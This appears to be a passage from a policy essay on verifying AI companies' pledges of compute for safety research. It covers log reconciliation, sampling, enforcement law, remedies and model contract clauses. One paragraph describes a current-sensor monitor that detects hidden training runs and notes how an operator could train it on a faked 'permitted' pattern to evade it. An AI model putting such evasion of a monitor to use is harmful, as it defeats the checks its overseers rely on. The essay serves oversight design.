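An accurate log can still omit chips, so the auditor next compares it with the chips the company owns and rents. The company with 2,000 A100s, 4,000 H100s and 4,000 B200s has 21.84 million chip-hours available in a 13-week quarter of 2,184 hours. If the log covers 19.2 million and the company can document another 1.53 million as idle time, 1.11 million chip-hours, about 5% of the total, remain unexplained.

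If the missing hours are all on B200s, the gap is larger than it looks. Weighted by arithmetic speed, each B200-hour counts as 2.28 H100-hours, so the company has failed to explain 8.4% of its compute. A safety team that got 20% of the compute in the company's records then got only

20% × (1 − 0.084) ≈ 18.3%

of the true total. The auditor should therefore reconcile each type of chip separately before converting anything to weighted chip-hours. Unexplained hours should stay in the base, so that the company loses by failing to explain them.

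The auditor can't rely on the company's own list of chips, but can ask Microsoft, Amazon or CoreWeave directly how many they supplied, just as financial auditors ask a client's bank to confirm the balance. Published accounts provide a rougher check. At an assumed average of $2.50 per H100-hour, the $5.6 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter would buy about 2.2 billion hours, or a million H100s running all quarter. If the log showed half as many, the company would need to explain why. Outside estimates are too imprecise for an audit, since the top of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's share of the world's compute is one and a half times the bottom. But such estimates could also expose a log that left out half a company's chips.

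It also helps to work backwards from the machines. The auditor can pick 50 servers at random from the suppliers' lists, choose a random hour for each and look for that hour in the log. If 5% of the hours are missing, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 92%.

### Sampling the labels

The auditor then has to check whether the work labelled as safety research meets the pledge's definition. Larsen and Dean would classify jobs using both AI and human judgement. One job in their sample log used 12,400 chip-hours to run a script called evals.py, which could be testing a model for deception or for skill at programming. The auditor has to read the code, ask the owner what the job was for and find out what happened to the results.

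No one can check every job, so the auditor samples them, giving each chip-hour the same chance of selection. A job that used twice as many chip-hours as another is twice as likely to be selected. Financial auditors often sample invoices this way, using dollars instead of chip-hours.

An auditor should draw jobs with probability proportional to their compute, because a few large jobs use most of it. Suppose 10,000 jobs are labeled as safety research. 9,900 of them used 10 chip-hours each and 100 used 10,000 each, and 20 of the large ones are really capability research, which together used 18% of the chip-hours. If the auditor drew 400 jobs with equal probability, there would be a 44% chance of missing all 20. If the auditor drew in proportion to compute, about 73 of the 400 draws would be one of those 20.

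Now suppose a company reports that 20% of its compute went to safety research. The auditor draws 400 entries labelled as safety, in proportion to compute, and finds 40 of them, or 10%, wrongly labelled. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) ≈ 0.03,

or about 3 percentage points, so the true rate of wrong labels is probably between 7% and 13%. The corrected share is

20% × (1 − 0.10) = 18%,

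give or take 20% × 0.03 = 0.6 points. The pledge should use the middle figure. If the company could claim the top of the range, it would gain from a small sample, because a smaller sample has a wider range.

The auditor would have to read four times as many entries to halve the margin of error, and this is rarely worth the effort. Disagreement about borderline jobs may well cause more error than chance does, so two people should judge some of the entries independently, and the auditor should report how often they differed.

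Sampling cannot find work that is missing from the log. In the example, all 400 entries could be correct even if the company trained its next model at a data centre in another country and logged none of that work. If the company with the 10% error rate also had the unexplained B200-hours, its safety share would fall from 18% to about 16.5%, but only the reconciliation would reveal this drop. Sampling the safety entries also doesn't show whether a correctly labelled job was worth running.

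### What the researchers report

A log of jobs omits experiments that a manager turned down and those that nobody proposed because earlier requests had failed. The public learned about the requests that OpenAI's managers refused only after the Superalignment team had disbanded, and only from anonymous sources.

The head of safety research should send the auditor a signed statement every quarter. It should list the hours the team received on each type of chip, the work the team couldn't do for lack of resources, and whether the head agrees with the company's figures. If the company reports 1.75 million B200-hours and the team counts 1.4 million, a fifth of the reported amount is in dispute. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as safety work by another team, but the auditor now knows to investigate it.

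Chief executives of US public companies sign comparable statements about their financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly signing a false one. A safety lead would face no such penalty, but having to sign would still make it harder to quietly accept a figure they doubted, and would give them a good reason to refuse under pressure.

The company should also keep a record of requests it refused, cut or left unanswered. Each entry should give the amount, the purpose, who made the decision, and why. Comparing approval rates between teams is more informative than totaling the refused chip-hours, which means little by itself because a team that expects a refusal may ask for twice what it needs. If the company approves 60% of what capability researchers request and 10% of what safety researchers request, it should explain the difference.

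The auditor should also interview other researchers, without managers in the room, because the head of a team can be too loyal or too frightened to complain. Other assessments already include employee interviews. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR interviewed Anthropic's employees and studied about 11 weeks of internal data for its November assessment. On a team of 25, colleagues could often guess who said what, so the auditor should publish only the overall findings.

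Staff who report a shortfall need protection from threats such as the loss of vested equity, which OpenAI used in its former exit agreements. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most capable AI models, offers limited protection. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law itself. A shortfall in pledged chips is usually neither. However, the law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company included its resource pledge in that framework, a shortfall could become a violation that these employees may report. The pledge itself should protect all other staff who report a shortfall.

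### Publishing the result

Larsen and Dean want each disclosure to include an estimate of its own error rate and a list of the discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Whether it includes them is a good test of how serious the audit was. If a company with thousands of chips and dozens of teams publishes a figure with no unresolved questions, somebody has probably left them out.

One proposal is to publish the pledge figures where misreporting has consequences. A company could start with its SB 53 framework and later move to its financial disclosures, where false statements bring real liability. The expected result is that chief executives and boards will check the figures themselves, for fear of signing something untrue.

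### How large the error could be

Larsen and Dean don't think a basic audit could withstand a company with strong reasons to cheat. They list seven kinds of attack. Five affect the path from the chips to the log, where a job can go unrecorded or be recorded as something else. The other two are using outside compute and misclassifying capability research. Executives might also deceive the auditor, or employees might conspire without the executives' knowledge.

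Larsen and Dean estimate that, with additional measures, auditors could hold the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure to cheat. That figure comes from their own reasoning about a proposed system, and no trial audits support it yet. They write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal, which they published quickly because they considered the matter urgent.

The effect of a 6% error on a pledge depends on where the error occurs. Suppose a company reports that 20% of its compute went to safety research. If the log omits 6% of the company's compute and the reported safety work is genuine, the true share is 18.8%. If the company has mislabelled 6% of its compute as safety research, the true share is 14%. A company that reported only 6% and mislabelled the same amount would have done no safety research. Mislabelling is the bigger danger, so the auditor should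 spend more time checking for it than searching for secret data centres.

A pledge to do a minimum amount of safety research is much easier to verify than a slowdown that caps capability research. To enforce a cap, an auditor has to show that no hidden work exists, which is very hard. With a pledge, the auditor can put the burden of proof on the company and disallow any hours the company can't document.

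Physical measurements could catch some false entries. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clipped a sensor around a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, running a model or training one. A program that had learned only the pattern of permitted work (idling and running models) flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the chip was training, even when Kimpson used one of five tricks to disguise it. When Kimpson hid training by alternating it with permitted work, the program detected all 188 episodes, after a median of three seconds.

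The monitor can miss later training if the operator secretly trains a model while the auditor records the "permitted" pattern. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, a rate that would mean about 1,100 an hour across 10,000 chips, so it suits spot checks better than constant monitoring of a whole cluster. It could reveal that a server supposedly answering customers was training a model, but it can't show whether the training was for safety research, because such a run draws current much like any other.

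*Recent work on AI workload verification*, by David (in Somerville) (2026), reviews tools for policing an international treaty and concludes that they aren't ready to deploy. Checking a company's pledge doesn't require most of them, because an auditor can visit the company, read the log and talk to the staff.

### Who could check today

Anthropic already has outside evaluators working in its offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees use company equipment there. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. These embedded evaluators can speak directly to staff.

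The embedded evaluators' remit includes Anthropic's safety commitments, which would include any resource pledge, and its published metrics, including how it divides its compute. But Anthropic hasn't promised safety research a specific amount of resources, so the evaluators have no target to compare the compute metric with. METR's November assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not how Anthropic divides its resources. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

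Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic could revoke all of its authority. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to decline the job. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it model access and usage credits, as Chan and Huamani note.

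Authority is the most serious concern for a pledge, because a company could end a reviewer's access just as a shortfall came to light. The contract should therefore last as long as the pledge. The social ties matter less for counting chip-hours than for judging whether a model is dangerous, and an accounting firm with no connection to AI research could reconcile the records. METR or a similar group would still be better at assessing the experiments.

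Other US companies will soon have auditors too. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026, and on December 3 they agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By December 31, each company has to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

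None of these commitments covers compute, staff or money for safety research. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) describes the auditor's task as monitoring the safety of the models. An auditor might ask about resources to judge whether a company can run its controls, but the commitments don't require it. The accord is also nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and it has no penalties and no deadline for the auditors to finish.

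AI companies' record on earlier promises to the White House is not encouraging. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on the commitments they made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The scores are based on what the companies disclosed, so some may have done more, but the public can't tell without an audit.

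The new auditors could still be useful. A company that has to hire one anyway can add a check of its resource pledge to the contract at little extra cost, and the board committee could review the result at the same meeting as the rest of the audit.

### Trade secrets

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, and gives compute information as an example of what is commercially sensitive. The concern is legitimate, because a competitor who knew how many chips a company had used for a training run could estimate how capable the next model would be and when it would arrive.

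A company can prove that it kept a pledge without publishing sensitive details. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a proposal for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research, suggests sharing the most sensitive figures only with governments or outside auditors. For a pledge, the auditor would see the whole log and the public would see safety's share. Anthropic has already published one estimate of that share.

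Secrecy can also leave readers with a conclusion and very little evidence. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised METR could publish its conclusions without a veto. Anthropic still redacted most of the key evidence in the November assessment. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. These disclosures are much better than silence, but readers still have to trust METR about a lot they can't check.

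A pledge can avoid this problem by listing in advance the figures that the company may never redact. These can include safety's share, the margin of error, the unexplained hours and the number of refused requests, since none of them contains information about how to build a model.

Cryptography may eventually reduce the need for trust. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer. A safety team with a right to the newest model could use such a proof to check that it wasn't testing a cheaper substitute. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a write-up by the research group FAR.AI, more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss this and other ways for outsiders to verify AI systems without unrestricted access.

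### Cost

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. That money pays for testing models, assessing their alignment and trying to break their safeguards. Checking a resource pledge is a much smaller job, so the figure is not a strong argument against audits for anyone with less money.

Suppose two reviewers each spend an hour on every one of 400 entries, four accountants spend six 40-hour weeks on the reconciliation, and two interviewers together speak to each of 40 researchers for an hour. This takes 800 + 960 + 80 = 1,840 hours. At $500 an hour, the audit would cost $920,000 a quarter. If Anthropic's safety research uses at least $200 million of compute a quarter, the audit would add less than half a percent to that cost.

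Building the log will probably cost more than auditing it, especially at a company that doesn't track its compute by workload. But scheduling software already records much of the information, and a company that spends billions on chips has its own reasons to find out who uses them.

Auditing a sample of log entries is a relatively heavier burden for small companies, because the sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the log. A small company could have its auditor read 100 entries instead of 400. With the same 10% error rate, its corrected share would be 18%, give or take 1.2 points, which is still precise enough to catch a serious shortfall.

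### Recommended wording

These clauses cover checking whether the pledge was kept. The auditor is also the independent reviewer in the clauses on staff and on what counts as safety research. The numbers are examples.

1. The Company automatically logs every job on the chips in the base. Each entry shows the chip type, hours, time, owner, model, code, data and any jobs that it started. Nobody may delete an entry, and old labels stay visible after a change.
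2. Every quarter, an independent auditor compares the log with suppliers' own records and with at least 50 servers chosen at random. Hours that the Company cannot explain stay in the base and do not count as safety research.
3. The auditor examines at least 400 entries labelled as safety research, drawn in proportion to weighted chip-hours, and reduces the reported amount by the percentage wrongly labelled. Work that the Company cannot document counts as wrongly labelled.
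4. The head of safety research sends the auditor a signed statement every quarter. It gives the resources that the team received, the work that it could not do for lack of them, and any disagreement with the Company's figures.
5. The Company records every request from safety research that it refuses, reduces or leaves unanswered for ten working days, with the reason and the name of the person responsible. It gives the auditor the same record for capability research.
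6. Current and former staff may tell the auditor about a shortfall, whatever any other agreement says. The Company may not dismiss or demote them for it, or withhold their pay or equity.
7. The auditor may not hold the Company's stock or earn more than 5% of its income from the Company. Its contract runs until it has reported on the final quarter of the pledge. If the Company ends the contract early, the auditor may publish its unfinished findings.
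8. The Company publishes the auditor's report within 45 days of the end of each quarter. It may replace total chip-hours with percentages, here and in the other clauses, if the auditor confirms the totals.
9. The Company may not redact safety research's share of each type of chip, the margin of error, the percentage of unexplained hours, the number of refused requests or any disagreement by the head of safety research. The auditor may disclose that other redactions exist and whether its conclusions depend on them.

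## Choosing between the three models, and dealing with a miss

An auditor may find that a company gave safety research 14% of its compute instead of the 20% it promised. The remedies in the pledge determine what happens next. The clauses described so far draw on research grants, procurement contracts and service-level agreements, which handle failure differently.

| | Research grant | Procurement contract | Service-level agreement |
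|---|---|---|---|
| What it specifies | Purposes and allowable costs | Characteristics and tested performance of goods | A measured standard of continuing service |
| Who measures | The recipient keeps records and auditors check them | The buyer tests the goods on delivery | Usually the provider |
| Typical evasion | Charging unrelated salaries and overhead | Delivering goods that fit the wording but do the job badly | Excluding failures or averaging them away |
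| Cost of checking | High, because people have to judge what the work was for | Moderate, and mostly at delivery | Low, once software records the measurements |
| Consequence of failure | The funder withholds or reclaims money, or ends the grant | The buyer rejects the goods until the supplier fixes or replaces them | The customer gets a credit |
| Resource it suits | Staff and money | Chips | Priority, waiting time and access to models |

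A large pledge needs parts of all three models. A small one can follow the model that suits its main resource. For example, a company that promises ten researchers needs time records but no acceptance tests.

### Someone who can refuse to pay

Grants, purchases and service agreements all have a counterparty who can refuse to pay. A government agency can withhold the next instalment of a grant, a buyer can return a faulty server, and a cloud customer can choose another provider for its next contract. A safety team has no such power over its own employer, so if the company delivers only half of what it promised, it keeps the other half.

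The company can make up for this by depositing money with an independent trustee before each quarter and getting it back once the auditor confirms delivery. Suppose it owes compute that costs it $200 million a quarter and would sell for $360 million. A deposit of 25% of the sale value would be $90 million. At 5% annual interest, tying up that money would cost a company that intends to deliver only about $1.1 million a quarter.

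A company can also sign the pledge as a contract with a university, a foundation or a large customer. A public announcement is usually not a contract under US law, because nobody has given anything in return for it. A partner that gives something in exchange, such as research or a payment, can sue if the company doesn't deliver.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how hard it is to enforce an unwritten understanding. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and later accused its leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that his gifts had carried no restrictions, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial. In May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict concerned only timing, which also matters for pledges. Setting quarterly amounts,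 rather than a single deadline four years away, gives each miss a date and makes it harder for lawyers to dispute when the company broke its pledge.

### What contract theory suggests

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employers who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. The worker in their model has limited attention, so a reward for one task draws effort away from the others. Their example is paying teachers by students' test scores, which critics feared would make teachers neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be, and sometimes a fixed wage is best.

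The same thing could happen with a pledge. If a manager loses a bonus when the safety team is short of chip-hours but not when it waits six weeks for help from an engineer, the manager will find the chips and let the team wait.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer can reduce the problem by putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. An AI company can set strict delivery targets for its infrastructure group, with penalties for missing them, and give its safety researchers a secure budget with no quota of papers or experiments. An employer can also restrict outside activities instead of rewarding the main work, and in their model these restrictions should be strictest when the main work is hard to measure. Safety research is very hard to measure, so a company shouldn't offer its safety researchers bonuses for helping with product launches.

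Hart and Moore's *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008) distinguishes performance within the letter of a contract from performance within its spirit. A court can enforce only the letter. For example, it can establish whether a caterer served food at a wedding, but not whether the cake was good.

In Hart and Moore's model, strict terms tend to protect goodwill. Each side feels entitled to the best outcome the contract permits, so looser terms leave more room for disappointment. Whoever gets less feels aggrieved and holds back cooperation, which Hart and Moore call shading. A safety team might stop volunteering for urgent tests before a release, and managers might take longer to answer its requests.

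Suppose a company pledges "between 10% and 20%" of its compute, and a percentage point is worth the same to the managers and the safety team. The team feels entitled to 20% and the managers to 10%. If the team gets 10%, it is 10 points short of what it expected. At 20% the managers are 10 points short, and at 15% both sides are 5 points short. The total is always 10 points, so the loss from shading is

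*θ* × (20 − 10),

where *θ*, a number between 0 and 1, is how strongly disappointed people retaliate. If *θ* is 0.5, the loss is worth 5 points of compute whichever share the company chooses. A fixed 15% leaves nothing to feel cheated about, but the company can't adjust it when circumstances change. This inflexibility is the real cost of a strict contract in the model.

Hart and Moore admit that their assumptions about behaviour are strong. They also assume that the parties negotiated under competition, whereas a safety team has one employer and often no say in the pledge. But an experiment by Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, also titled *Contracts as Reference Points*, gives the theory some support. It found much less shading under rigid contracts than under flexible ones.

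The theory also suggests which terms to fix. Hart and Moore expect contracts to be strict on terms where the parties' interests conflict most, such as price, and looser on the nature of the work. An ordinary employment contract fixes the wage and lets the employer choose the tasks. A pledge can likewise fix the amount of compute and let the safety team choose the experiments.

Frydlinger and Hart propose adding guiding principles such as loyalty and equity to contracts to cover situations nobody foresaw, and support the idea with case studies and interviews. A useful principle here would be that the company treats safety research no worse than capability research. Under that principle, if a fire destroyed a third of the company's chips, both kinds of research would lose a third of their compute.

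### The case for a loose pledge

Research priorities change. When Anthropic wrote the first version of its safety policy in September 2023, its models were essentially chat programs. By 2026 they could write and run code and operate computers. A detailed research plan from 2023 would have committed money to problems that later became less important, and would have omitted the most useful experiments of 2026.

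Strict terms can also deter companies from pledging at all, and their lawyers will point out that making no pledge avoids the risk of being sued for breaking one. Suppose there are ten companies of equal size. With loose terms, six of them each promise 20% of their compute and deliver 5%. With strict terms, only two make a pledge, each for 10%, and deliver it in full. The loose pledges produce 6 × 5% = 30% of one company's compute for safety research, and the strict ones produce 2 × 10% = 20%.

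This argument is serious, but it is stronger against strict research plans than against strict delivery. A pledge can fix the amount, the quality and the proof while leaving the research agenda free within a broad safety purpose. A company that worries about the amount can promise less. In the example, if all six companies promised 6% and delivered it, safety research would get 36 points. Loose pledges also make it hard for the public to tell which companies deliver, so an honest company gets little credit for the compute it gives up.

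A company that won't accept binding terms can still offer proof that it does what it pledged. Anthropic now publishes "nonbinding but publicly-declared" safety goals and says it will openly grade its own progress. If it set such a goal for safety research compute and had an outside auditor grade it, the goal would be weaker than a binding pledge but far better than an amount that nobody checks.

### Comparing remedies

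Suppose a company owes its safety team a million chip-hours this quarter and delivers 700,000. The hours cost the company $2.50 each, and customers would pay $4.50.

| Remedy | What the company does about the missing 300,000 hours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment | Pays their value to outside safety researchers | Missing the target can be profitable if the price is too low |
| Rejection and cure | Replaces unsuitable chips within 30 days | The experiments still start late |
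| Credit | Adds 5% of the quarter's amount, or 50,000 hours | It keeps the other 250,000 |
| Make-up delivery with interest | Delivers the hours later, plus extra | They may arrive after the model's release |
| Handover in advance | Has already given the resources to an outside body | The outside body may lack access to the newest models |

Repaying a shortfall at cost would be too cheap, because the company could sell the undelivered hours for $1.35 million, repay $750,000 and keep the $600,000 difference. It should report its compute spending at cost, but repay any shortfall at the price customers would have paid.

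Interest on missed hours has to keep up with the growth of the company's compute. If that compute triples every year, it grows by about 31.6% a quarter. A company that missed a delivery of 300,000 hours would have to deliver about 395,000 a quarter later to give the team the same share of its compute. At 5% interest it would deliver only 315,000, about 80% of that, so it would gain by delivering late.

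Credits suit service failures such as a long queue, where the team still got most of what it was due. Rejection and cure suits hardware that fails a test. Make-up delivery is the best remedy for a shortfall in compute, as long as the safety team can choose when to use the hours.

Handing over a resource in advance protects the recipient best because the company no longer holds it. This works well for money, which a foundation can spend on outside researchers even if the company later changes its mind. It works less well for compute, since many of the most valuable experiments need the company's unreleased models, and few companies would send those to a university. It's better to keep most of the compute in-house and hand over money if a shortfall persists.

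### Who could enforce a public pledge

The safety team and the public usually can't sue. In the United States, enforcement falls mainly to government lawyers and, once a company sells shares, to investors.

#### Consumer protection

Federal law and similar state laws ban deceptive business practices. To prove that a broken promise was deceptive, the government generally has to show that the company never meant to keep it, had no reasonable basis for it, or later misled people about its progress. It may also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and few people choose a chatbot because of its maker's spending on alignment research.

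Florida is nevertheless using OpenAI's 20% pledge against the company. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), dated June 1, names Sam Altman as well as OpenAI. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, Florida alleges the same 1% to 2% on older chips that Farrow and Marantz reported in April.

The pledge is a small part of the case. PPC Land (2026) counts ten claims in more than 80 pages, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and deceptive trade practices, and most of the attention is on ChatGPT's risks to the public. OpenAI could also point to the pledge's narrow base and July 2027 deadline. Its 2024 assurance to the Senate that it was keeping the pledge may be easier to test, because that statement described what the company was doing at the time.

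Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and any profits from the alleged misconduct. If a court treated the announcement as a single violation, the maximum penalty would equal the price of 4,000 chip-hours at $2.50 each. If it counted a separate violation for every Floridian who relied on the announcement, the total could be very large.

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. The case isn't about compute for safety research, but if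 a court accepts that public assurances about safety can be misleading business statements, a false report on a resource pledge could be one too.

The case also shows that even a state can struggle to get a company's records. California served a subpoena on OpenAI in September and alleges that OpenAI has responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. An auditor with a contractual right to the compute log could request it without first needing a subpoena.

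#### Securities law

A company that sells shares is liable for false statements that would matter to investors. The rules are strictest for the registration statement in which a company first offers shares to the public, because buyers can sue over a material error without proving that the company intended to deceive them. On November 17, Anthropic was still waiting for its registration statement to take effect. It planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $61 billion at the middle of that range.

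Investors can enforce a precise pledge more easily than a vague one. Courts often dismiss phrases such as "a substantial fraction of our efforts" as too general for an investor to rely on, but an auditor can show that "20% of our compute in every quarter" is false. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer the vague phrase.

The larger problem is that investors sue over financial losses. A company that secretly moves chips from safety research to paying customers may earn more, at least for a while. Shareholders would have a claim only if the share price fell when the truth came out, and any damages would go to them, not safety research.

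#### California's SB 53

SB 53 fits best if a large developer includes its pledge in the safety framework that the law requires it to publish and follow (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The state doesn't have to show that customers relied on the framework or that investors lost money.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can bring a case, according to National Law Review. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For a company that owes $200 million of safety compute a quarter, a $1 million penalty is half a percent of one quarter's obligation.

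Vague wording also makes the law harder to enforce. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this reading and called the wording "ambiguous". A company could defend a pledge with no stated base in the same way. The ban on misleading statements also exempts statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

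State officials are still working out how to apply SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack, which state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls a mistake. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California needs better ways to evaluate AI systems and to ensure that serious incidents are reported to the state. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws (*Regulating the Frontier*, AEI, 2026), so a pledge in a published framework could soon matter in three states.

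SB 53 also lets a company change its framework without anyone's permission, but the company has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could therefore remove its pledge as long as it explained why.

### When a company changes its mind

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a major safety commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the original version, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The new version, 3.0, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

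Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but the company still couldn't show whether they were dangerous, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Second, governments had done less than it had hoped. Third, some of the later safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic said it could have defined those safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

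Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Critics saw a company dropping a promise just as keeping it was about to become expensive. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some concluded that safety commitments from AI companies are worthless.

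Anthropic publicly explained its decision to drop the old policy, and rewriting a promise openly is better than keeping it in letter only. But people had relied on that policy because it was supposed to hold under competitive pressure, which was one of the reasons for dropping it.

Most of Anthropic's reasons wouldn't justify withdrawing a resource pledge. Chip-hours are much less ambiguous than dangerous capabilities, and a company can give them to its safety team without help from governments or rivals. The concern about falling behind competitors also applies to a resource pledge, but the company can estimate the harm before choosing what percentage to pledge.

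How Anthropic made the change also suggests some rules for revising a pledge. It announced version 3.0 on February 24, and the policy took effect the same day, so outsiders had no time to object. Anthropic keeps its old versions online and offers marked-up comparisons for the three updates that followed by the end of May, but it lists none for version 3.0, which made the biggest change.

A pledge should require the company to give notice before reducing its commitment. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute this quarter and 1,316 the next, and wants to cut safety's share from 20% to 5%. Two quarters' notice would preserve the 15% difference for both quarters, or about 347 units, which may be enough for the team to finish its main experiments. The company should also publish its reasons, a marked-up copy of the pledge, and a statement from the head of safety research. It should never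 be able to change the rules for a quarter that has already begun or cancel what it owes from an earlier one, because it could then erase a miss by rewriting the pledge.

Companies need more freedom to increase a pledge than to cut it. If an increase were as hard to reverse as the original pledge, a company might never offer one. A company can instead announce an increase for a fixed period, such as a year, after which the pledged share returns to the earlier minimum.

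### If the company dissolves the team

OpenAI's pledge arguably outlived its Superalignment team, but once the team was gone, nobody had a clear right to ask for the compute.

The clauses on hardware, priority and auditing make this risk worse in one respect, because they rely on the head of the safety team. If the post is vacant, the company can't get consent for late or preemptible hours, but there is also nobody to report a shortfall. The company might also appoint a successor who won't challenge it. The independent reviewer should therefore hold the head's powers until it approves a replacement.

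A company can dissolve a team in practice without announcing it. If managers move 14 of its 25 researchers to product work over six months, the team still formally exists. The successor clause should apply whenever a team loses more than half its staff within two quarters, whatever the company calls the change. It should also cover a sale of the company. Otherwise a buyer could take over the chips and models without being bound by the pledge.

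### Recommended wording

These clauses cover remedies, enforcement and revision. The numbers are examples, and the credits for poor service apply separately.

1. The Company signs this pledge as a contract with an independent research foundation, which provides an annual review of the research in return and may enforce the pledge in court. The Company also includes the pledge in its published safety framework.
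2. Before each quarter, the Company deposits a quarter of the market value of the compute it owes for that quarter with an independent trustee. The trustee returns the deposit when the auditor confirms delivery.
3. The safety team may reject resources that do not meet this pledge. The Company has 30 days to replace them.
4. Any remaining shortfall in compute carries over to the next quarter and grows by the same percentage as the base, plus five percentage points. The head of the safety team chooses when to use these hours.
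5. If the Company still owes compute after two quarters, it pays the market value to outside safety researchers, starting with the deposit. This payment settles the debt.
6. Where this pledge does not settle a question, the Company treats safety research no worse than capability research.
7. The Company may increase its pledge at any time, permanently or for a stated period. To reduce it, the Company gives two full quarters' notice and publishes its reasons, a marked-up text and statements from the head of the safety team and the auditor.
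8. No reduction may exceed a quarter of the promised amount in any 12 months. No change may affect a quarter that has begun or anything that the Company already owes.
9. If the Company dissolves the safety team, or the team loses more than half its staff within two quarters, the independent reviewer takes over the powers of its head until it approves a successor. If it has approved none within 60 days, the Company pays the market value of the unused resources to outside safety researchers until it does.
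10. The Company may not sell or transfer its main AI business unless the new owner accepts this pledge in writing.

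## A complete pledge, drafted and tested

A hypothetical lab announces that it will give "20% of our compute for safety" and adds no details. The lab has 2,000 A100s, 4,000 H100s and 4,000 B200s. A manager who wants to keep this promise while giving up as little as possible can combine several of the usual evasions.

### From 20% to 2%

| What the lab does | Calculation | What safety research has left |
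|---|---|---|
| Counts chips, and gives the safety team all the A100s | 20% of the chips, but 4.6% of the arithmetic capacity | 4.6% |
| Lets other jobs preempt the team's jobs, so that two thirds of the time is useful | 4.6% × 2/3 | 3.1% |
| Counts unrelated work, which takes up a third of the useful time | 3.1% × 2/3 | 2% |

Safety research ends up with a tenth of the announced share. The lab can defend every step, because it never defined "compute" or "safety".

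This is an illustration, not an estimate for any company. The hardware step measures capacity by arithmetic speed. If it used memory bandwidth instead, the final figure would be 3.6%. The preemption step assumes that another job interrupts each safety job every six hours, and that the safety job loses two hours each time. It also compares the team's chips with chips that never lose time. If the lab's other jobs kept 90% of their time, the final figure would be 2.3%. The relabelling step simply assumes that a third of the work is something like content moderation under a new name.

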